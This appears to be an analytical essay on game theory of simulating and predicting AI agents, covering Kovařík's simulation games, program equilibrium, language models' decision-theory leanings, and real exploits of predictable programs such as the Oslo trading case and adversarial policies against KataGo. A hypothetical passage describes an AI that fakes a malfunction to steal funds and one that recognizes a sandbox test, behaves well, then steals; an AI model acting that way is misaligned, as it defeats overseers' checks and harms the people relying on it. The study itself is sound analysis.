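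Some owners may also randomize their agents' offers to make them harder to learn. One of the freight programs picks each offer at random from a range set to give up at most 5% of its expected result. But it computes the choice from a seed based on the negotiation, so a seller with the code and the seed could work out the offer.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much errors in a stand-in can affect the estimated value of a strategy. The error at each of the opponent's turns is the largest difference between the probability the stand-in gives to any event and the true probability. If the best possible result counts as 1, the estimate is wrong by at most the sum of these errors. With five turns and an error of 2 percentage points at each, an estimate in the machine example could be off by up to 10% of $300, or $30.

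The paper concludes that a negotiator who picks the best-looking strategy loses at most this sum. That seems too optimistic, because the stand-in could overrate a bad strategy by $30 and underrate a good one by $30, and the negotiator could then lose up to $60. The formula is most useful when the errors are small. If the stand-in accepts $699 but the real agent has instructions to refuse it, the error at that turn is 100 percentage points, and the formula no longer guarantees the seller anything.

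## When does simulating an agent pay, and when should the agent allow it?

Running a copy of an agent takes computing time and effort, and the agent's owner can often decide how much the other side sees. Kovařík and colleagues use simulation games to study when to simulate an agent and how much its owner should reveal. In these games, one player, the simulator, can give up a fixed amount of her payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do and then choose her best response. The other player knows she has this option but can't tell whether she has used it. Each player takes the other's incentives into account, whereas the predictor in the Adversarial Offer and Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule.

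### The value of information

The value of information is the average amount the simulator gains by knowing the other player's action before she chooses. Let p(b) be the probability that he takes action b, and let u(a, b) be her payoff when she takes action a and he takes b. Then

VoI = Σ p(b) × max u(a, b) − max Σ p(b) × u(a, b),

where both sums run over his actions b and both maximums over her actions a. The first part is her average payoff if she can respond to each of his actions separately. The second is the most she can get by choosing one action without knowing his.

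If a simulation costs c, she earns VoI − c more by simulating than by making her best choice without it. She therefore always simulates if VoI is above c, never does if it is below c, and is willing to do either if the two are equal. So VoI must equal c in any Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching) in which she simulates only some of the time.

The value of the information gained by simulating an agent depends on how the agent behaves. If the simulator already knows what the agent will do, the information is worth nothing and she has no reason to run the simulation.

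### Alice, Bobble and the $100,000

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take everything.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
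| Alice trusts it | Alice +$25,000, Bobble +$25,000 | Alice −$100,000, Bobble +$150,000 |
| Alice walks out | Both $0 | Both $0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she walks out and nobody gains anything. Bobble then shares part of the AI's code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to see what it will do.

Let d be the probability that the AI defects. If d is below 20%, Alice does better by trusting the AI without simulating it than by walking out. In that case, a simulation saves her $100,000 if the AI was going to defect, so the value of information is $100,000 × d. This equals the $7,000 cost when d is 7%.

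Alice's own probability of simulating, s, has to leave Bobble with no reason to change its instructions. A cooperative AI earns Bobble $25,000 whether she simulates it or not. A defecting AI earns $150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. The two are equal when

$150,000 × (1 − s) = $25,000,

which gives s = 5/6. Alice therefore simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

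Full cooperation would be worth $50,000 to them together, so they lose $8,750. About $5,830 of this goes to programmers, and the other $2,920 comes from deals that Alice turns down after a simulation shows that the AI would defect. They can't avoid this loss by agreeing that the AI will always cooperate, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations and Bobble would be tempted to change the instructions.

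The cost of a simulation affects how often the AI defects, but not how often Alice checks it:

| Cost of a simulation | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| More than $20,000 | Nearly always | Never | $0 | $0 |

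Above $20,000, simulation costs more than the information can ever be worth to Alice.

Cheap simulation makes this cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice thinks the AI will defect at least 72% of the time, even a $7,000 simulation isn't worth buying, because she would probably just learn that she should walk out. Bobble then has no reason to make the AI cooperate, so the original outcome remains an equilibrium alongside the better one.

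Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of trust games, in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. Except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the amount deducted from the simulator's payoff for simulating is small enough.

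### Games in which simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so simulation can help only the simulator. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. The second pays the first $1 if the numbers match, and the first pays the second $1 if they don't. Without simulation, both pick at random, and the first player loses 80 cents per round on average. If she can simulate the second player, she always matches his number and wins $1 minus the cost of simulating. She therefore simulates in every round if it costs less than $1.80.

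Being able to simulate can also make the simulator worse off. The table shows one of the paper's examples, with the simulator's payoff first in each pair.

| | He plays left | He plays right |
|---|---|---|
| She plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| She plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, he plays left, which is better for him whatever she does. She responds with down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If she can simulate him for free, there is a second equilibrium in which he plays right because he expects her to find out and respond with up. She then gets 1 and he gets 2. The owner of a negotiating agent gains in the same way by fixing a low limit and letting the seller confirm it.

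In a third example, simulation hurts both players. Two people can start a business together that earns each of them 100. The second partner protects his profits with a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. The first partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but she would almost certainly fail and go to jail, so she doesn't try. If she can easily simulate how he chooses his password, she will steal the money. He expects this and refuses to start the business.

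Probably no simple rule covers every game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to tell whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without it. But if simulating lowers a player's payoff only slightly and no two payoffs are equal, a computer can quickly find all the equilibria and compare them.

### When the simulator can't predict the random draws

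These results assume pure-strategy simulation, which predicts even the agent's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* studies mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probability of each choice.

The paper explains the difference between pure-strategy and mixed-strategy simulation using rock-paper-scissors. Alice plays against a robot that Bob has sent, which chooses each move with probability one-third. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns which move is coming and wins every time. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that all three moves are equally likely, so she does no better than before and has wasted the resources she spent on simulating.

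It also matters whether the robot itself makes the random choice. Suppose Bob instead owns three robots, one for each move, and rolls a die to decide which to send. Either kind of simulation then reveals the move, because Alice examines the robot after the roll. To protect himself, Bob needs a robot that makes the random choice using a source that Alice can't reproduce.

The same unpredictability can destroy cooperation in the trust game. The 2024 version has slightly different payoffs. Alice lends Bob $100,000, and his robot either makes a profit of $40,000 for them to share or steals the loan. A simulation costs $2,000. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth

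$20,000 × q − $100,000 × (1 − q)

to Alice, which is positive if q is above 83.3%.

Bob can therefore replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will still trust it, because she has already spent the $2,000 on the simulation and trusting the robot is better than walking out. Bob's average gain rises from $20,000 to $33,200, while hers falls to $200, which is less than the simulation cost. Since Bob can do this whenever she simulates, simulating never pays, and the only equilibrium is again the one where Alice walks out.

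The argument depends on Alice accepting any robot that leaves her a small expected gain. If she could bind herself to refuse every robot that isn't certain to cooperate, Bob would gain nothing from sending one that cooperates 83.5% of the time, and the game would be the same as with pure-strategy simulation. In equilibrium, Bob would send a robot that defects 2% of the time, and Alice would simulate 80% of the time. She would gain $17,600 on average and he would gain $20,000. A software agent could follow such a rule more easily than a person who has just paid for a report.

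### How partial trust helps

Alice can also do better without binding herself if she has a safer way to deal with Bob. In the paper's example, she could secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. With this partial trust, each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Bob can steal only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially.

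A robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time no longer gets full trust from Alice, because partial trust is worth more to her. She gives full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. At that level, Bob earns $29,400 on average. A less cooperative robot would get only partial trust and earn him at most $14,300, so he has a reason not to go below 88.2%. Alice gains $5,900 from trusting the 88.2% robot, which is enough to pay for a simulation.

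In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates Bob's robot 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. The table compares the average gains at a simulation cost of $2,000.

| What Alice can do | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the robot's exact action | $17,600 | $20,000 |
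| Learn only its probabilities | $0 | $0 |
| Learn only its probabilities, with partial trust available | $3,400 | $17,200 |

Bob does best when Alice can predict his robot's random draws. If she can't, he can exploit her, but she expects this and trusts him less.

Partial trust solves the problem only if Bob gains enough from full trust that a less cooperative robot isn't more profitable for him. The paper also proves that mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing his own. This is why it matters that the robot can't distinguish partial from full trust.

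### Should the owner publish the agent's code?

An owner gains by making the agent easy to simulate if other people would otherwise refuse to deal with it, and loses if they would use what they learn from simulating it against it. The table shows the owner's result in four of the games above.

| Game | Nobody can simulate the agent | The other side can do so cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble | $0 | Up to $25,000 |
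| Left or right | 1 | Up to 2 |
| Matching numbers from 1 to 10 | Gains 80 cents | Loses $1 |
| Business with a password | 100 | No business |

In the first two games, the result without simulation also remains possible.

Newcomb's problem resembles the trust game, so an agent that takes one box would want the predictor to read its code. In the Adversarial Offer, however, a buyer who follows causal decision theory would want to hide its code.

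Publishing the code helps in the trust game only if the agent will cooperate. An AI that chose the most profitable action after receiving Alice's money would take the $150,000, and a simulation would reveal this. But Bobble's instructions causally affect the result of the simulation, so even a company that follows CDT has a reason to make the AI cooperate, as long as it writes the instructions before Alice runs the simulation.

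The owner can also publish some parts of the agent and hide others. Bob would like Alice to see the random draws that decide whether his robot cooperates, but not the ones that generate its passwords. If he publishes the seed for the cooperation draws, he should generate the passwords from a separate, secret source. With mixed-strategy simulation, a randomly generated password stays safe. The 2024 paper uses this fact to construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation benefits both players but pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

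An owner who hides everything about his agent keeps his passwords, trade secrets and negotiating limits secret, but he loses deals with people who need to check the agent. Publishing everything gets him those deals, but he then has to protect the agent from exploitation in every other game it plays. For example, someone who downloads the code to check that the agent won't steal can also use it to find the most the agent would pay.

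Bobble has little reason to make its code especially easy to read, because its average gain is $25,000 at any simulation cost between zero and $20,000. Alice, however, gains $1,250 for every $1,000 that the cost falls. The 2024 paper points out that Bob could pay Alice to simulate his robot, but she would then be tempted to do the job carelessly and keep some of the money.

Making code hard to read may also not be enough to hide what it does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour from its source code. The 239 programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always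 cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was correct for 88% of the programs, and for 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate about programs that made random choices.

In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Agents told to maximize their score or to use deception only moderately exploited agents told not to exploit anyone. In that setting, cooperating and showing one's code did not hurt an agent much.

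Publishing code also fails to build trust if the other side can't rely on what it sees. Kovařík and colleagues note that an owner could supply fake source code or change the program after sharing it. The AI also must not be able to tell a simulation from the real interaction. Suppose Alice always simulates, but Bobble's AI recognizes the test with probability r, and when it does, it behaves well and later steals the money. Defecting then earns Bobble $150,000 × r on average, which is more than the $25,000 from cooperating if r is above one-sixth. Simulation therefore wouldn't deter Bobble if the AI recognized one test in five.

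### When both sides can read each other's code

Program equilibrium extends this idea to cases where players submit programs that can read each other before choosing an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that can achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each is searching for a proof about the other's search. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other's DupocBot finds no proof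 and defects too, so the player gains nothing by switching. But the programs have to be able to see the relevant behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are those of the original game. For example, if a player can only test the other's program on certain inputs, the program can behave differently on the rest. In the paper's experiments with eight programs, cooperation generally increased as the programs learned more about each other, with some exceptions when they knew very little.

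## Do today's AI agents reason in the way these offers exploit?

In the Adversarial Offer, the seller profits from a buyer who estimates a box's value without treating his own choice as evidence about what is inside. Most of the recent language models that researchers have asked about similar problems don't seem to reason this way, but some do. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, games against similar models and small training experiments. No published experiment seems to have tested a language model on the Adversarial Offer itself, with either a real predictor or one that is only described.

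### Ability and attitude

A model might buy a box because it accepts the causal argument, or because it has misunderstood the offer. A dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors first published in 2024 helps to tell these explanations apart. Its ability questions, such as which act CDT recommends in a given story, have right answers. Its attitude questions are about what the model itself favours, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version (DTBench) has 407 ability questions and 130 attitude questions. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing would score 40% on the ability questions.

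The best models now make few mistakes on the ability questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. A model that accurate can work out what each theory recommends, so its own choice probably reflects a preference rather than confusion.

More capable models also tend to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) credits Oesterheld's team with discovering this trend and quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found it again. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, describes the trend in Anthropic's results as nearly a straight line, but notes that Claude Mythos was far from choosing the evidential answer every time, despite having almost the maximum score on the ability questions. Weaker models give fewer evidential answers,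 but they aren't necessarily consistent causal reasoners, because a model that misunderstands a question may pick the causal answer by accident.

In the comments on the review, a member of the dataset's team listed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Sixteen of them also tested something else. For example, one asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her AI agent will learn to act more causally. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a causal answer but may only reflect its view of an assistant's duties. In 13 of the other 17 questions, EDT agrees with its closest rivals, so Opus 4.7 does sometimes side with CDT against all of them.

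Yudkowsky and Soares developed one of these rivals, functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of the reasoning it shares with its copies and predictors. The dataset can barely distinguish this theory from EDT. This hardly matters for the Adversarial Offer, because Oesterheld and Conitzer expect theories of this kind to decline it too.

Informal tests also suggest that models favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. jacktlab asked the major models directly, with web search turned off, and all of them endorsed one-boxing (*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*). *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports the same result for later models, but describes its test as an exploration and notes that a rigorous version would need thousands of runs.

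Unlike the models, most human specialists favour taking both boxes: 73% of 48 decision theorists did in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, while 21% favoured taking one. Among 1,071 philosophers of all kinds, the figures were 39% and 31%.

A one-boxing answer is weak evidence of how a model would treat a new offer. Newcomb's problem is famous, and according to the write-up of the later test, models may have learned their answer from online discussions in which one-boxers are common. Neal argues that even a causal reasoner would take one box if it thought it might be the predictor's simulation.

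### Games against a similar player

Kundu and colleagues tested how models use this kind of information when they have to act. Nine models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma against another agent. The researchers told each model how similar the two agents were, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten replies at each level.

The similarity score has much the same role as the seller's accuracy. Suppose that each player gains 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gains 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. A causal reasoner defects, because this earns one point more whatever the other player does. Now suppose that a player treats the score, b, as the chance that the other player makes the same choice as he does, and expects the other player to defect otherwise. Cooperating is then worth

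b × 1 − (1 − b) × 1 = 2b − 1

points and defecting is worth nothing, so he cooperates if b is above 50%. If he instead expects a player who doesn't match him to do the opposite, defecting is worth 2(1 − b) and he cooperates only above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was much more common.

Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, six of the nine always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. A second model checked the replies for 17 types of justification. It mostly found justifications about the player's own payoff and rarely any about the total for both players. A model that reasons this way about the Adversarial Offer would value a box at $0.75 and decline.

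The other three models behaved differently:

- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even at 100%. Replies like its own tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that the model could not influence, which is the reasoning that the seller exploits.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of replies at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose unpredictably at every level, with a slight increase in cooperation as the score rose.

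Even the models that cooperated didn't always use the score as a probability. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when the researchers told them that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described how different the players were instead of how similar. A seller might therefore sell more boxes by saying she is wrong a quarter of the time than by saying she is right three-quarters of the time.

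These experiments show that a seller can't assume that a language model will buy. To look for one that will, she could easily run the same game on many models and approach those that defect at 100% similarity. But no one has shown that defecting in this game predicts buying a box. A model that defects might still refuse on the grounds that the seller expects to profit.

### What learning from rewards does

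Training can move a model towards CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi, a language model from Moonshot AI, by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more common. Kimi played a game with the payoffs above against a copy of itself, and favoured CDT more afterwards.

This could happen because of the payoffs. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p − 1 points on average and defecting earns 2p. Training that rewards each copy for its own score therefore favours defecting by one point at every value of p. If both copies learned to defect, each would score zero, whereas each would score one point if both cooperated.

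In 2021, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse proved a general result of this kind about value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings and come to prefer the acts with the highest estimates. They allowed the rewards to depend on the learner's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each act), as they would if a predictor had studied the learner. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that such a learner can settle only on a policy that passes the ratificationist's test, and that it may never reach the best policy.

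Aryal and colleagues use a small Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and has an accuracy of α. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the chance of a full box is

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent that always takes one box earns $9 on average, and one that always takes both earns $2. But for any fixed probability of taking one box, the chance of a full box is the same whichever choice the agent makes, so taking both earns $1 more. A value-based learner can therefore settle only on taking both, which earns $2 on average.

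Their own agent compares whole policies instead of single acts. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent may hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities and judges each policy by the hypothesis that is worst for it. The agent took one box, the best policy, whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. However, the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Its success seems to come from comparing policies, not from assuming the worst.

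In the Adversarial Offer, a value-based learner's learned behavior depends on what the seller can predict. If the seller correctly predicts which box the learner buys in 75% of sales, even when the choice is random, each purchase loses the learner 25 cents on average. The learner therefore learns to decline, as an EDT buyer would, without needing a theory of why the box is usually empty.

If the seller knows only the learner's probabilities and forecasts by drawing independently from them, the learner can keep buying. When it buys B1 80% of the time, B1 is full 20% of the time, so buying B1 loses 40 cents on average, while buying B2 gains $1.40. The learner shifts towards B2 until the two boxes earn the same, which happens when it buys each half the time and gains 50 cents on average. It might overshoot and keep swinging between the boxes, and a seller who followed the swings could profit.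 A language model that buys by reasoning about a single offer has no earlier losses to learn from.

### Decision rules that decline

An owner who wants an agent to refuse the offer can change its decision rule, but each change makes the agent do worse in some other situation. The table compares some rules on the original offer and on Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor.

| Rule | Adversarial Offer | Newcomb's problem |
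|---|---|---|
| Orthodox CDT | Buys and loses $0.25 on average | Both boxes, $101,000 |
| EDT | Declines | One box, $900,000 |
| Judging each act by its worst plausible probability | Declines if the range is wide enough | Both boxes, $101,000 |
| CDT with a policy chosen before the forecast | Declines | One box, $900,000 |
| Never buying from a predictor | Declines | Doesn't apply, since nothing is for sale |

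An EDT buyer declines only if he believes the seller is accurate enough. If he thinks she is right 60% of the time, he values a box at $1.20 and buys it. But if she is actually right 75% of the time, he loses 25 cents on average. She therefore has a reason to hide her record from him.

EDT also exposes an agent to other schemes, such as the $100 million demand on the share-trading agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe. Replacing CDT with EDT in an agent that others can inspect therefore changes which offers exploit it. Soares and Fallenstein think that attempts to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider its choice have largely failed.

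Critics also say that EDT confuses signs with causes. In the standard example, the Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless, but a condition that causes cancer also makes people want to smoke. EDT seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the condition. Its defenders reply that in realistic versions, a person who has noticed the desire to smoke already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it.

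Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest modifying CDT so that an agent judges each option by the worst probability it considers plausible. Suppose a buyer is sure that the seller forecast a purchase, but thinks the chance that she forecast B1 could be anything from 25% to 75%. At worst, either box has only a 25% chance of being full and is worth $0.75, so he declines.

If his range were only 40% to 60%, a box would be worth at least $1.20 to him and he would buy. In general, if his range runs from ℓ to 1 − ℓ, he buys when the prize is above 1/ℓ dollars. The seller profits when the prize is below 1/(1 − q) dollars, where q is her accuracy, so she can exploit him only if q is above 1 − ℓ. To rule this out, his range has to reach at least as high as her accuracy.

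With an unpredictable coin, this buyer does better than an orthodox causal buyer. The coin's average gain is the same whichever box the seller forecast, so he strictly prefers flipping it. If he thinks she may have left both boxes empty to punish randomization, his worst case is losing $1, so he declines. A language model that follows this rule would need a tool to flip the coin, since models randomize badly by themselves.

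But he also refuses good bets that involve no predictor. Suppose he can buy one of two $1 tickets, one paying $3 if it rains tomorrow and the other paying $3 if it doesn't. If he has no idea about the weather, he refuses both, although one of them must have at least an even chance of paying. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of two such bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Seamus Bradley disagrees for agents whose probabilities are imprecise.

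Aryal and colleagues measured a similar shortfall in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly between two options that paid off 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better option could also cause a loss of 1,000. The table shows the median regret, or how much less the agent earned than it could have with full knowledge.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Worst-case agent | Ordinary agent that expects the right share | Ordinary agent that expects 1% |
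|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent avoided a very large loss when the ordinary agent had the wrong expectations, but in mostly safe worlds its regret was about 100 times the ordinary agent's. Similarly, a purchasing agent that treated every seller as a possible predictor would probably turn down many good deals.

A causal reasoner who could commit before the seller made her forecast would commit to declining, because the commitment would then affect how she filled the boxes. Casper makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent would choose to rewrite its own code beforehand. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of causal decision theory that always follows the policy it would have committed to before the first decision of a problem.

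In the two-day version of the offer, this buyer refuses to pay 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale. But in the one-day version, the seller makes her forecast before his only decision, so he still buys and loses 25 cents on average. The rule also makes choices depend on irrelevant events. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor studies the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The rule recommends taking one box because Thursday's decision came before the prediction, but it would recommend taking both if the agent had not had a decision to make about the peppermint.

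The owner of a software agent can avoid part of this difficulty by writing the policy into the agent before anybody studies it, but must then foresee the kinds of offers the agent will meet.

*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* describes a scheme that tricks a causal agent into poor choices, and it attributes the agent's vulnerability to the usual view of causes as physical processes ordered in time. It shows that a version of causal decision theory (CDT) based on structural causal models avoids the trap. These models use equations to represent which quantities determine which others, and they need not follow the order of events. The protection depends on the agent correctly modeling the causal links between its choice and the predictor's.

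The simplest instruction is never to buy from anyone who has predicted the agent's choice. It requires no decision theory, but the agent has to recognise predictors, and a seller can easily keep quiet about her forecasts. If the agent can't tell sellers apart, it must refuse all of them or risk buying from a predictor. Suppose that ordinary offers are worth 50 cents to the agent on average and offers from predictors cost it 25 cents. Refusing everyone is then better only if more than two-thirds of sellers are predictors.

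A broad rule also excludes harmless predictors, such as a shop that forecasts what a customer wants and stocks it. Both sides gain from that sale. The owner could narrow the rule to sellers who profit when their forecast is right and lose when it is wrong, as the seller in the Adversarial Offer does. The agent would then have to work out how each seller makes money, and a seller could disguise the offer by having someone else fill the boxes.

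## Do inspectable AI systems make these offers practical for the first time?

There seems to be no record of anyone making money from an Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that if a CDT agent could never face one, this would be "the most convincing defence" of CDT. They doubt that such agents are safe from these offers, because anyone who can predict a CDT agent has a reason to make one. People have profited from predicting players and programs for decades, and someone making an Adversarial Offer could use some of the same methods.

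### Rock-paper-scissors

The rock-paper-scissors program needs only a record of past moves, and it reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not mention any exchange of money.

Such programs also play each other, and some of the strongest on a public leaderboard win over 80% of their matches, compared with 50% for random play, according to daniel.lawrence.lu's *Rock Paper Scissors algorithms*. A program can do this with a much smaller edge in each round. If it wins an average of 22 more rounds than it loses in a 1,000-round match, it will win about 80% of its matches. With the same accuracy in a three-box offer, a seller would earn less than two cents per dollar.

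### The traders who predicted a robot

In late 2007 two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently noticed a weakness in a program that traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. It belonged to Timber Hill, a market maker, which is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earns the difference. The program raised both prices whenever someone bought from it and lowered them whenever someone sold to it, however few shares changed hands. Norway's Supreme Court described how the two traders exploited this (Norges Høyesterett, 2012).

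Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner, sells at 101, and moves both prices by one krone after each trade:

| Trade | Price per share | Program's next prices |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 1,000 shares | 101 | Buys at 100, sells at 102 |
| Trader buys 10 shares, five times | 102 to 106 | Buys at 105, sells at 107 |
| Trader sells 525 shares | 105 | Buys at 104, sells at 106 |
| Trader sells 525 shares | 104 | Buys at 103, sells at 105 |

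The trader pays 106,200 kroner and gets back 109,725, a profit of 3,525. The five small purchases cost little but raise the price of all the shares he bought at the start. He has to finish within minutes, before other traders interfere, so the method worked only with shares that few people traded.

The two men had no access to the program's code. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. The charges covered 72 incidents over about four months. The men sometimes lost money, but one gained 243,000 kroner before fees and the other 156,442, together about $75,000 at the time.

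A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, and an appeal court acquitted them. The prosecutor Knudsen (2012) notes in *Robotsaken* that all five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation. Three of them still voted to acquit, partly because the men had traded openly, had done little harm to the market and had used a tactic that other traders accepted. The majority had some doubt about this result, so the case doesn't give people a general right to exploit trading programs.

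Timber Hill changed its program, but the majority pointed out that a firm may reasonably accept some such losses, because a more careful program could cost more than it saves. A program that loses on a few trades can still make money overall.

### Gambling machines and trading bots

Gambling machines compute their results with pseudorandom generators, so someone who knows a machine's generator and its state can predict the results. In 1995 Ronald Harris, a programmer who checked gambling machines for Nevada's regulator, worked out which numbers a keno game in Atlantic City would draw. An accomplice won $100,000, and the size of the win led investigators to both men. In 2014 a member of a Russian group filmed slot machines in a St Louis casino. His colleagues worked out the generator's state from the recordings and signalled him when to press the button. He won more than $21,000 in two days.

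On a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, anyone can often see a purchase before it goes through. Some trading bots look for large purchases, buy the same asset just before they go through, and sell it just afterwards at a higher price. In 2021 a programmer set a trap for these bots with a token called Salmonella, which gave every buyer except its owner only a tenth of the amount they bought. He placed large purchases as bait, the bots bought first, and he reportedly gained about 100 ether, then worth nearly $200,000.

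US prosecutors later accused two brothers of taking about $25 million from such bots in 2023. According to the indictment, the brothers tested which trades attracted the bots, then placed bait and used a software flaw to change the order of transactions. They denied the charges, and their first trial ended without a verdict.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position but did not use its weights, and KataGo stayed fixed during training. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, their program won more than 97% of games against it when KataGo played at superhuman strength. It won by luring KataGo into particular blunders,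 which strong human players could also learn to do, but it lost to human amateurs.

The attack worked better when it simulated KataGo more accurately. KataGo normally examines many possible continuations before it moves. An earlier version of the attacking program played against a KataGo that looked ahead only a little. It won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not look ahead at all, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's whole search. But simulating the search multiplied the attacker's computation by the amount of searching KataGo did.

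KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attacker that won 65% of its games against an improved version. The developer then trained KataGo on positions from that attacker too, but another attacker still won 56% of its games. The defence made the attacks less successful but didn't stop them.

### Did any victim knowingly accept a loss?

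| Case | What the predictor forecast | Information used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors program | A person's next move | Past moves | 61% more wins than losses |
| Oslo traders | How prices would change after a trade | Trades with the program | About 399,000 kroner before fees |
| Keno and slot machines | The machine's draws | The generator and, for slot machines, filmed results | $100,000 and over $21,000 |
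| Salmonella token | Which trades the bots would join | The bots' public trades | About 100 ether |
| KataGo attack | KataGo's moves | Unlimited queries to its network | Over 97% of games |

Apart from the rock-paper-scissors players, all the victims were programs with fixed behaviour. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer differs from them because he knows that the seller has predicted his choice, knows how accurate her predictions are, and buys anyway. Timber Hill's program and the trading bots made no allowance for someone predicting them, and the casinos didn't know that anybody could. People who play a rock-paper-scissors program may know that it is predicting them, but they can lose only the game.

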